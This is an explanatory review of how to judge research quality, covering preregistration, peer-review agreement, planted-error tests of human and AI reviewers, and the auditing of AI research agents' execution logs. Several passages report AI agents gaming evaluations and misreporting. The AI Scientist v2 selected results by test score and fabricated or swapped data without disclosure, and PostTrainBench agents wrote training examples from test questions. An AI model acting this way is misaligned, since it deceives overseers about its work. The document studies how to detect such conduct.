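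Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each contained at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose. Thirteen had undisclosed changes in the analysis, and 12 had them in the rules for excluding data. The true number of departures is probably higher, because Claesen and colleagues counted doubtful cases as following the plan.

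Some departures are justified, such as switching to a better test when the data violate an assumption of the planned one. Others are trivial, as when one team recruited 81 children instead of 80 and reported it. But readers who see the badge will assume the researchers followed the plan, and the journal had not reviewed any of these plans. As *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out, departures are easier to spot in a Registered Report, because reviewers evaluate both the plan and the final paper.

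### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to vindicate these reforms. Four laboratories had spent six years testing 16 new effects in social and behavioural science and repeating one another's tests. The repeated effects were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, according to the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working*. The average in earlier replication projects was about 50%. Protzko and colleagues, who included the centre's executive director, Brian Nosek, credited practices such as large samples and preregistration.

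In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer report that the project did not set out to study replicability, and that its authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although they claimed to have done so. The project's original subject was the decline effect, a tendency for findings to shrink as scientists keep studying them. The Fetzer Franklin Fund, which financed the project, lists several registered plans, but a week after the critics wrote to the authors, the authors still could not tell them whether any plan covered the published analyses. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) describes this exchange and suggests that the authors' reputation may have made reviewers feel less need to check.

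The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after investigating it for more than seven months. Its notice also faulted the authors for choosing outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The paper stated that the laboratories had to preregister their pilot studies. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she found only a handful of those plans, and that an early draft had let each laboratory decide whether to preregister. The laboratories used the pilots to pick the 16 effects. If they picked effects that were already likely to replicate, the high replication rate is weak evidence about the effect of preregistration.

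The authors wrote that they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*), and they planned to submit a new paper. One of the critics, commenting on Hullman's post, denied that this had been a simple mistake, because the authors had also left out results that did not support their headline or moved them to the supplement. The retraction does not show that the 16 effects are false. Because the authors had made their plans and drafts public, the critics could prove that the outcome had changed. In that sense preregistration worked, but only after publication, when outsiders took the trouble to read the documents.

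### What a plan cannot repair

Researchers can follow a plan exactly and still learn nothing if their theory or measurements are poor. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, compares preregistration to his own specialty, Bayesian inference, saying that both can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good. He thinks preregistration helps indirectly, by making strong-looking results harder to get from a sloppy study, so that researchers have less reason to run one. He fears that reformers have sometimes presented it as a way to do solid science without rethinking theory and measurement. Hullman has become more hostile, and now thinks that promoting such practices as a recipe does harm.

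Defenders reply, as Gelman reports, that nobody meant preregistration to fix science by itself, and that it is a tool for specific problems. This is fair, but it means that a grader should ask what a plan tests before giving a study much credit for having one. The agent could follow a registered plan exactly and still have a probe that detects obedience, or labels that miss strategic deception.

A Registered Report answers this objection better, because reviewers at Stage 1 can reject the measurement itself. But they can reject it only for flaws they know about, so they will miss any that nobody has discovered yet.

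### When running another experiment costs a few cents

Experiments on AI systems make it much easier to search for a convenient result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that an experiment that takes time and money to repeat with human participants can be repeated with a language model in seconds, for pennies. Researchers can also vary many more details, including the exact wording of the prompt, the version of the model and how to handle refusals.

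To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero (the anchor pushed estimates away) to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even present a few models that agree as evidence that the finding is robust. The demonstration somewhat overstates the problem, since models may really differ in how much they anchor, but a reader who sees only one version can't tell how much the result depends on the researcher's choices.

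Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the rules for retries and refusals, and the planned analysis. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the pilot results shaped the hypothesis. To claim that a finding is robust, they list all the variations beforehand and report every one. They can change the experiment midway if the plan contains a rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

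The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason it is needed, since expense no longer discourages researchers from trying variations until one works. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can rerun the version that worked but can't see the ones the researchers abandoned. The argument is convincing, though the evidence that preregistration works is thinner than Vaccaro suggests. Vaccaro cites *Preregistration in practice* as evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results, but the study found neither. Cheap experiments also allow a remedy that psychologists seldom have, because a grader can ask for all the variations to be run.

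Vaccaro has in mind human researchers who study AI agents. The form suits the probe study, whose subject is a chat model, but the researcher in that study is also an AI agent. An agent can run a hundred pilots before it commits to a plan. If it tests a false claim in a hundred independent ways, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Registering a version that passed and running it once on new data would bring the chance of a false positive back down to 5%.

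That protection has gaps. A model with its randomness turned off gives much the same answers to the same prompts, so a rerun on those prompts provides no new data. A version may also have worked because of a quirk rather than luck. If the agent has settled on a kind of request that never sets off the probe, new requests of that kind won't set it off either, and graders would need to see the pilots to notice. The agent could also register twenty studies of a false claim, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one positive result, and submit only the best.

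Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, and relies partly on the risk to their reputation to deter them. An agent has no career to protect, and a date it types into its own file doesn't prove when it wrote the plan. The software that runs the agent therefore has to record the timestamp in a log that the agent can't backdate. The same software could attach a list of all pilots and earlier registrations to the plan, and withhold the final test requests until graders have approved the plan.

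If the company also fixed the agent's reward for the study when it approved the plan, on condition that the agent follows the plan, the agent would gain nothing by making the alarms disappear. But it would also have no reason to report a flaw it discovered in the plan halfway through. Human researchers often depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons, so the company would need to let the agent propose a change and have graders judge it, preferably before they see how the change affects the result.

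## How well reviewers agree on methods and find errors in them

Approving a plan before the results exist protects a study only if reviewers can tell a good plan from a bad one. Researchers have tested reviewers either by comparing several people's verdicts on the same work or by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Agreement is the weaker test, because reviewers can agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that both choose papers by how many references they contain.

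### Review confined to method

Most journals and conferences ask reviewers for a single verdict that combines soundness, novelty and importance. A few, such as *PLOS ONE*, ask only whether the work is technically correct and leave readers to decide whether it matters. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) invite machine-learning researchers to debate this model for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The model is attractive because it drops the questions that depend most on taste. Cortes and Lawrence also call rigour a more objective criterion than novelty, although they did not measure agreement on the two separately.

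Medicine has a more structured version. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, has its reviewers rate each clinical trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in the trial pushed its result in one direction. The current tool, RoB 2, covers five domains: the randomisation of patients, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers answer set questions in each domain, then rate the domain, and finally the whole trial, as low risk, some concerns or high risk. They don't consider how important the trial is. (Whether badly rated trials give wrong results more often is a separate question.) Reviewers using a similar tool for the probe study might check whether any test dialogues were also in the training data.

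### Agreement beyond chance

In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, so they agreed on 74%. But each committee rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44. If they had picked that many at random, they would have agreed on about 61% of the papers, both accepting 7% and both rejecting 54%.

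Cohen's kappa measures how far judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is 35% less disagreement than chance would produce, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. That figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without them, kappa would be about 0.31. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

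Individual journal reviewers agree even less. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. They suspect that published studies overstate agreement, because smaller studies tended to report higher agreement, as would happen if small studies that found low agreement went unpublished.

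Kappa can make graders look worse than they are when nearly all the work deserves the same verdict. Suppose two graders read 100 probe studies and each fails five, with only one in common. They agree on 92 studies, yet kappa is only 0.16, because two graders who each fail 5% at random would agree on 90.5 on average.

When the mix of good and bad work is more even, kappa gives some indication of how useful the graders are. In the probability model above, half of all studies are sound, and the first grader passed 80% of sound studies and 40% of unsound ones. Two graders like that would have a kappa of 0.17 if their mistakes were unrelated. Two who pass 95% of sound studies and 10% of unsound ones would have a kappa of 0.72. Shared mistakes would raise kappa even though the graders were no more accurate.

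### Do reviewers agree more about methods?

The most direct test would be to have the same reviewers score soundness and importance separately, then compare how well they agree on each. None of the studies described here reports that comparison. Bornmann and colleagues also note that very few studies have looked into why reviewers disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. It tested factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small.

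The 2021 NeurIPS experiment weakly suggests that reviewers disagree less about soundness than about merit. The conference accepted a paper if either of its two committees wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, meaning an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The committees split on 203 papers, but the conference rejected only four of these for a fatal flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The organisers surveyed the people who had overseen the split papers, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. Still, some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other missed, and a flaw that both missed would have counted as agreement.

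Risk-of-bias ratings, however, suggest that reviewers do not agree easily even when they judge only method. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), four raters independently applied the tool to 70 trials. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.16, almost the same as the average for journal reviewers, who also judge importance. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since they come from different versions of kappa and different kinds of verdict. But the raters should have agreed much more than this if judging only method made agreement easy, especially as they spent an average of 28 minutes on each trial.

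The overall figure hides large differences between steps:

| What the raters judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Randomisation of patients | 0.45 |
| Selective reporting of results | 0.30 |
| Missing data | 0.22 |
| Departures from the intended treatment, when the trial asks what following the treatment does | 0.21 |
| Departures from the intended treatment, when the trial asks what being assigned to it does | 0.04 |

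In studies of the older Cochrane tool, agreement ranged even more widely, from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for how researchers generated the random sequence, according to *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*. This may be because a paper can describe its random sequence in one sentence and raters know which answers are acceptable, while judging selective reporting requires them to work out what the researchers measured but did not report.

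Some of the disagreement looks preventable. Minozzi and colleagues blame unfamiliar terms, the wording of the questions and raters' poor knowledge of the subject, and recommend training raters together beforehand. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports much higher agreement among its external reviewers on several domains of the older tool, and attributes this partly to setting exact rules in advance. For example, if a trial used envelopes to hide upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients, the reviewers accepted them only if they were numbered in sequence, opaque and sealed. But such rules mainly produce agreement among people who share them, and the external reviewers' ratings still agreed poorly with those of Cochrane's own reviewers.

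Reviewers' judgments of a paper's methods are also influenced by its conclusion. In the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, the 210 reviewers preferred a forged manuscript when its result was positive. They also scored its methods higher in that version and found more errors in the version without a positive result, although the methods were identical in both, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010).

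### Planted errors and human reviewers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number.

A larger experiment gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, but it helped only slightly. Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often and were especially likely to miss errors about the study's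 context.

The physician Trisha Greenhalgh, writing in *Times Higher Education*, objects that such counts treat reviewing as a hunt for errors. When she took part in one of these experiments, she wrote a quick paragraph dismissing the paper and went back to work, and nobody asked her for a fuller list. Reviewers like her notice more than they write down, so the averages probably understate what people can detect. But this can't explain the whole result. Among the reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study who did *not* reject the paper, fewer than 40% mentioned the biased randomisation, and they had no fatal objection that would have given them a reason to stop there.

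Journals normally use more than one reviewer, which catches more errors. If each finds 29% of the major errors, as for the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers who miss errors independently of each other would find 64% between them. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved so quickly that older tests are a poor guide to current reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on machine-learning papers with 145 planted errors, most of them contradictions. The models found 12% of the errors, or 22% when told to verify the paper's claims. When the models saw only the text, they gave about the same marks to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted.

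Newer systems do far better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, ranging from typos and slightly misquoted numbers to reversed conclusions. The best system on astrophysics papers found 71% of the errors in them, and the best on machine learning papers found 81%. These rates are much higher than the *BMJ* reviewers', but the errors were of a different kind, and no human reviewers took the same test.

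The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request, the best and worst of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. Detailed instructions also helped, especially with the weaker models. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked only to write a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without running any calculations. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the cited papers to check the citations, although it had access to them. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to open the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Developers who want a grader to check something should therefore make the check a required step.

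A reviewer that objects to everything will catch every error, so false alarms count too. On papers without planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Weaker models can raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they were asked about from eight journals, and one flagged them in almost every article.

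Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The benchmark SPOT (2025) therefore uses errors that led to published papers being corrected or retracted. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 such errors in proofs and equations without special tools. But proofs are among the steps in research that are most clearly right or wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how well models find errors in experimental design.

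It also matters whether a reviewer objects for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts marked where each flawed answer goes wrong. Researchers can use these marks to check whether a judge who rejects an answer has found its actual flaw. Experts beat the best models of early 2025 on some of these tasks, but models have improved a great deal since.

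### Judging the design of an experiment

Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because such faults usually lack a clear right answer. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested some of these judgments, with the automation of alignment research in mind. They turned experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,000 words, then made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, such as more tuning for one of the compared methods. The flaw typically changed 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder proposal in each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

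Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. But graders normally see one proposal at a time. When the models scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and no other model did better. Ebadian and colleagues also gave the models a rubric for each item, but this did not close the gap.

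The first grader in the probability model would score 70% on this second test, counting ties as half. So the best model did about as well as that grader, who raised the share of true results by only seven percentage points. The comparison somewhat understates the best model's ability, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel of models found easy, and human experts judged only about 86% of the pairs to be valid. On the other hand, each pair contains a single planted flaw, while real plans can have several that interact.

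The models' explanations are more worrying than their scores. The models often identified the flaw but excused it because it was common practice or because the proposal openly described it. One model noticed that a proposal leaked information about the right answers, but preferred that version to the original because it disclosed the leak. A grader who rewards transparency regardless of what the researcher discloses will approve some bad experiments, even though transparency is normally a virtue in research.

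On a harder subset of the pairs, models did better when asked more specific questions. Telling them that one proposal contained a flaw helped, and telling them what kind of flaw it was helped more. Graders of the probe study would probably also do better if asked whether the probe could be responding to obedience than if asked whether the method is sound.

### Faults that leave no trace in the text

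A planted error has to be detectable from the text. Alharbi, for example, made sure that each altered claim conflicted with something elsewhere in the paper. Detection rates from experiments with planted errors therefore overstate the share of all faults that reviewers catch. If half of all faults can't be detected from the text, a reviewer who finds 80% of the rest catches only 40% of the total.

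Reviewers cannot detect some faults by reading a paper because its text is false or incomplete. *SciCoQA* (2026) collects cases in which a paper's code does something different from what the paper describes, taken partly from attempts to reproduce published work. Someone who reads only the paper cannot notice these differences. Missing controls are less clear-cut, because a grader can see that a test is absent only after thinking of it.

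| Possible fault in the agent's report on the probe | Where a grader could see it | How well graders do |
|---|---|---|
| The summary and the results give different AUROCs | In the report | Well: the best AI reviewers found 91% of planted numerical errors |
| A cited paper does not support the agent's definition of lying | In the cited paper | Moderately: the best found 47% of planted citation errors in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning |
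| The agent tuned its own probe more than the one it compares it with | In the report, if it describes the tuning | Unreliably, as *Tampered ML* found for flaws of this kind |
| No test separates obedience from truth | Nowhere, unless the grader thinks of it | Unknown |
| Some test dialogues were also in the training data, although the report denies it | In the code and data | They can't tell from the report |
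| The agent dropped test requests that set off the probe | In a record of the agent's work | They can't tell from the report |

The claim that steps are easier to judge than conclusions holds best for the first row, where a grader can check an exact statement against something else. It is weakest when an agent infers that a model is honest because a probe detected nothing. Graders can read this step in full in the report, but they have no agreed standard for judging it. None of these experiments tested a judgment of that kind.

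## Checking the full record of the work

A complete record of the agent's work would let a grader check whether any test dialogues were also in the training data and whether the agent dropped requests that had set off the probe. The report may not show either fault. Researchers in other fields kept such records long before AI agents existed, and medical researchers have measured the benefit of checking them.

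### Audit trails

An audit trail is a set of documents that lets an outsider trace a conclusion back to the evidence and decisions behind it. It is especially useful in qualitative research, such as interview studies, where nobody can simply rerun the analysis. Lincoln and Guba proposed in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry* that an auditor should examine such a study's documents and answer two questions: whether the researcher's process was acceptable, and whether the data support the findings. UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching page from the University of Connecticut, lists the six classes of records that they took from Halpern (1983). Most have a clear counterpart in the probe study:

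| Class of record | In a qualitative study | In the probe study |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, field notes, survey results | The dialogues and the chat model's answers |
| Reduced and analysed data | Summaries, working hypotheses, hunches | Probe scores, alarm counts, working hypotheses |
| Synthesis | Themes, findings, the final report | The agent's drafts and final report |
| Process notes | Notes on method | The agent's notes on why it took each step |
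| Intentions | The proposal, personal notes, expectations | The company's request, the approved plan, the agent's predictions |
| Development of instruments | Pilots and preliminary forms | Earlier probes and alarm thresholds that the agent tried |

A reviewer who receives only the final report sees part of the third row. The last row would show whether the agent tried thirty thresholds before choosing one that raised few alarms. But human researchers compile their own records, so they can leave out an inconvenient pilot study or write their notes after they know the result.

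### What record checks achieve in clinical trials

In clinical trials, monitors visit hospitals and compare the trial's data with patients' medical records. This is called source data verification. Its earliest reported use was in 1746, and estimates of its share of trial costs range from 25% to 40%, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*.

More checking does not necessarily produce better trials. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to heavy or light monitoring. Monitors verified every patient's data at the heavily monitored sites. At the others, they made fewer visits and concentrated on the most important data, mostly from a sample of patients. Auditors who did not know each site's group then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients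 and found at least one major violation for 64.2% of patients under heavy monitoring and 59.2% under light monitoring. The two groups' results were practically the same after adjusting for differences between trials and sites, although heavy monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site. Brosteanu and colleagues calculate that heavy monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a major violation by 8.2 percentage points at most.

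Both groups had some monitoring, so this does not show that trials can do without it. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing whether they can. Every site in an HIV trial had central and local checks, and a random selection also had yearly visits. According to Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a review of eight studies, major or critical problems were found for 6.4% of participants at sites with visits and 3.8% at sites without. The visits found more problems but cost an extra $2 million, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's validity.

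Checks against the source find even less when people have recorded the data carefully. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Covid-19 trial in which staff filled in a short checklist for each patient every day, and some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically. After the trial had closed its treatment arms, a funder demanded extensive verification. Checking the records of 333 patients took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million. It changed 0.36% of the data fields, at about $4,900 per change, and did not alter any of the trial's conclusions. The paper covers only this trial, so it doesn't show how much verification would find in one whose data were recorded carelessly.

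Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on the trials' rules, which were often needlessly complicated. In 227 cases, for instance, staff ignored a rule for adjusting treatment. They conclude that no amount of monitoring can make up for poor design. Similarly, a complete and accurate record would not fix a probe that detects only obedience.

Monitors found problems at about the same rate per patient checked in both groups (62% and 64%), so checking a sample is enough to reveal problems that occur often. A small sample will probably miss rare ones, though. If an agent tampers with one trajectory in 100, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a tampered one.

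### What an auditor gains from logs and code

The software that runs an AI agent can keep an execution record, which logs every action the agent takes, every result it gets back, and any reasoning it writes down, so the agent doesn't have to compile the record itself. Programs can then do much of the checking that hospitals pay people to do.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help. They studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to develop methods for classifying sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. They tested the systems for four pitfalls, then asked a separate AI auditor to detect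 each pitfall in finished projects:

| Pitfall | Test | What the systems did | Auditor's accuracy: paper alone / with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Choose four of 20 datasets | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list; The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones if it saw earlier methods' scores | 57.5% / 72.5% |
| Training on test data | Some test labels are wrong, so very high scores are suspicious | Neither did this, but both sometimes replaced the data | 45.5% / 80.0% |
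| Reporting only the flattering metric | Two equally good metrics give different results | No sign of this, but some choices depended on the order of the metrics | 49.0% / 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments | Both shifted towards candidates with high test scores | 53.5% / 70.0% |

The last pitfall was the clearest failure. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and to keep the test data for a final check. The AI Scientist v2 never selected the candidate with the worst training and validation results when its test score was also the worst, but selected it 49% of the time when Luo and colleagues gave it the best test score.

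When Luo and colleagues tested for training on test data, they found a fault they had not been looking for. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy even though 20% or 30% of the test labels it had been given were wrong. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own data, and it sometimes left this out of the final papers. An agent that replaced the test requests in the probe study without reporting it would be doing much the same thing.

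Across all four pitfalls, the auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing because half of the projects contained the pitfall. With logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the faulty projects, up from 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, down from 44%. In the probability model above, an auditor that flagged unsound studies this accurately would raise the share of positive results that are true from 60% to 61% with papers alone, and to 72% with logs and code. With logs and code, it would pass 70% of sound studies and 22% of unsound ones. Because each kind of study produces half of the true findings, it would also discard 54% of the true findings.

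The false alarms would be a bigger problem if faults were rare. If only 5% of projects had the fault, about one accusation in eight would be correct. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so better models should raise fewer false alarms. But the test was easier than a normal audit. The auditor's instructions named the pitfall to look for, and when too few real projects contained that pitfall, Luo and colleagues inserted it by hand and edited the logs to match.

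They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The evidence supports this, but the comparison adds logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Turning a record into a score

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent handles evidence, using only the execution record and the rules of the task. A model answers many small questions about the record, and ordinary code does the counting. This avoids asking the model for one verdict on a long log, which would require an auditor to trust the model's reading of it. Because the method does not use a correct answer or the final result, it could in principle be applied to research whose conclusion nobody can check.

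It works in four stages:

1. Code divides the log into steps, each containing an action, the result it returned and the agent's notes.
2. A language model reads five steps at a time and writes labelled notes called cards. Some cards record actions, such as running a check or revising earlier work. Others record statements, such as a prediction or an assumption that the agent relies on without testing. Each card has to quote its step, and code discards the card if those exact words are not there.
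3. The model answers narrow questions about the cards, such as which prediction a check tested. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. Code assembles the cards into a graph, with links from statements to the actions that tested them.

Every statement in the graph starts as untested, and only the result of an executed action can change it to supported or contradicted. If the agent wrote that it had ruled out obedience but never ran a test of it, the claim would remain untested. The agent also couldn't falsely claim afterwards that it had predicted a result, because code finds the step where the prediction first appeared. This works like the timestamp on a preregistered plan, but only if the agent can't edit the log. Matching a quotation proves only that the agent wrote those words, so the model still has to judge whether they amount to a prediction.

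Nearly all the scores follow one rule:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a particular response. For example, each experiment an agent launches is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion from it.

Shi and colleagues work through the experiment score for one run. The agent carried out 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the standing of something it had stated, either by giving the first evidence for or against it or by reversing an earlier result. It also launched 62 experiments. In 30 cases it read the result, judged it, and did not later withdraw the judgment because of a bug or a misreading. The experiment score is the average of the two rates:

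(33/59 + 30/62) / 2 = (0.559 + 0.484) / 2 = 0.52

The agent learned nothing new about its stated ideas from almost half of the checks, and it drew no lasting conclusion from more than half of its experiments.

There are three other scores. The evidence score measures whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen. The revision score is the share of contradicted ideas that the agent later repaired or explained. In the same run, the agent did so for all three contradicted ideas, but it received no revision score because the method requires at least five opportunities. The last score covers reward hacking, meaning manipulation of the evaluation, and equals 1/(1 + k) for k instances, so one instance halves the score however long the run is.

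Opportunities come from what the agent wrote and did, so the method mostly misses ideas that never occurred to the agent. In the probe study, an agent that never thought of obedience would lose no marks for failing to test it, and could outscore an agent that raised the possibility and then forgot about it. Graders would need to supply the missing alternatives themselves, perhaps when they approve the plan.

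### Cheating and false improvements

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. Most of the runs came from PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. In the other runs, agents designed computer chips or tried to beat the speed record for training a small model.

PostTrainBench's auditors had ruled on whether agents trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. They found cheating in 11 of the 90 runs they ruled on. The new method flagged 10 of these without access to the rulings, and missed the other because the script that created the training data was not in the record. It also flagged 13 runs in which the auditors had not found cheating. These flags may also be correct, because the method covers more kinds of misconduct, such as repeating a training run with different random seeds and reporting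 the best result. But nobody has established how many of them are correct.

The records also show how agents cheat. The models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of the 36 instances of reward hacking in PostTrainBench. In 22 of these, the agent used test questions to write training examples, typically by finding the questions its model had failed and writing examples to cover them. Someone who saw only the resulting score would have mistaken it for progress.

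Agents were also poor judges of their own results. The chip-design and speed-record benchmarks logged the true result of many experiments, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' verdicts. Of the results that agents judged to be improvements, only 16% on the speed record and 29% on chip design beat the run's previous best. On chip design, the rate was slightly higher, at 31%, for experiments that the agents had not commented on.

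On the speed record, the main reason was noise. Repeating the same training run changed the result more than most of the agents' modifications did, so a modification could easily look better by luck. As a result, 60% of the agents' follow-up experiments on this task started from an improvement that was not real. The agent with the probe could make the same mistake if it kept every change that raised the AUROC slightly. A grader with the record could see that the agent never repeated a measurement.

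The best runs kept trying new ideas for longer than the worst runs. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The number of such ideas had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the outcome, while the total number of steps had almost none (0.03). On chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of experiments but produced 10% of the gain.

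This finding is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues looked at various statistics and singled out the one that best separated good runs from bad. The strongest of several correlations tends to shrink on new data. Agents might also keep producing ideas because they are more capable, in which case forcing a weaker agent to do so would not help much. The number of late ideas isn't one of the four scores, and the study does not show that runs with better evidence or experiment scores got better results.

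### Agents that gather evidence and ignore it

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a similar kind of graph to study how agents respond to evidence. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for changes.

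They then took a sample of the trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and mark how the steps were connected. The patterns they looked for were often missing:

| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
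| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on the same hypothesis | 7% |

The labels seem reasonably reliable. On 25 trajectories, human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time.

But these percentages are shares of trajectories, not of opportunities. The first row means that agents ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% of trajectories, not that they ignored 68% of the evidence. An agent that saw 20 pieces of evidence per trajectory and independently ignored each with a probability of only 5.5% would produce the same figure. Similarly, an agent can't revise a refuted belief in a trajectory where nothing was refuted. Shi and colleagues' revision score avoids this problem by counting only ideas that the evidence contradicted.

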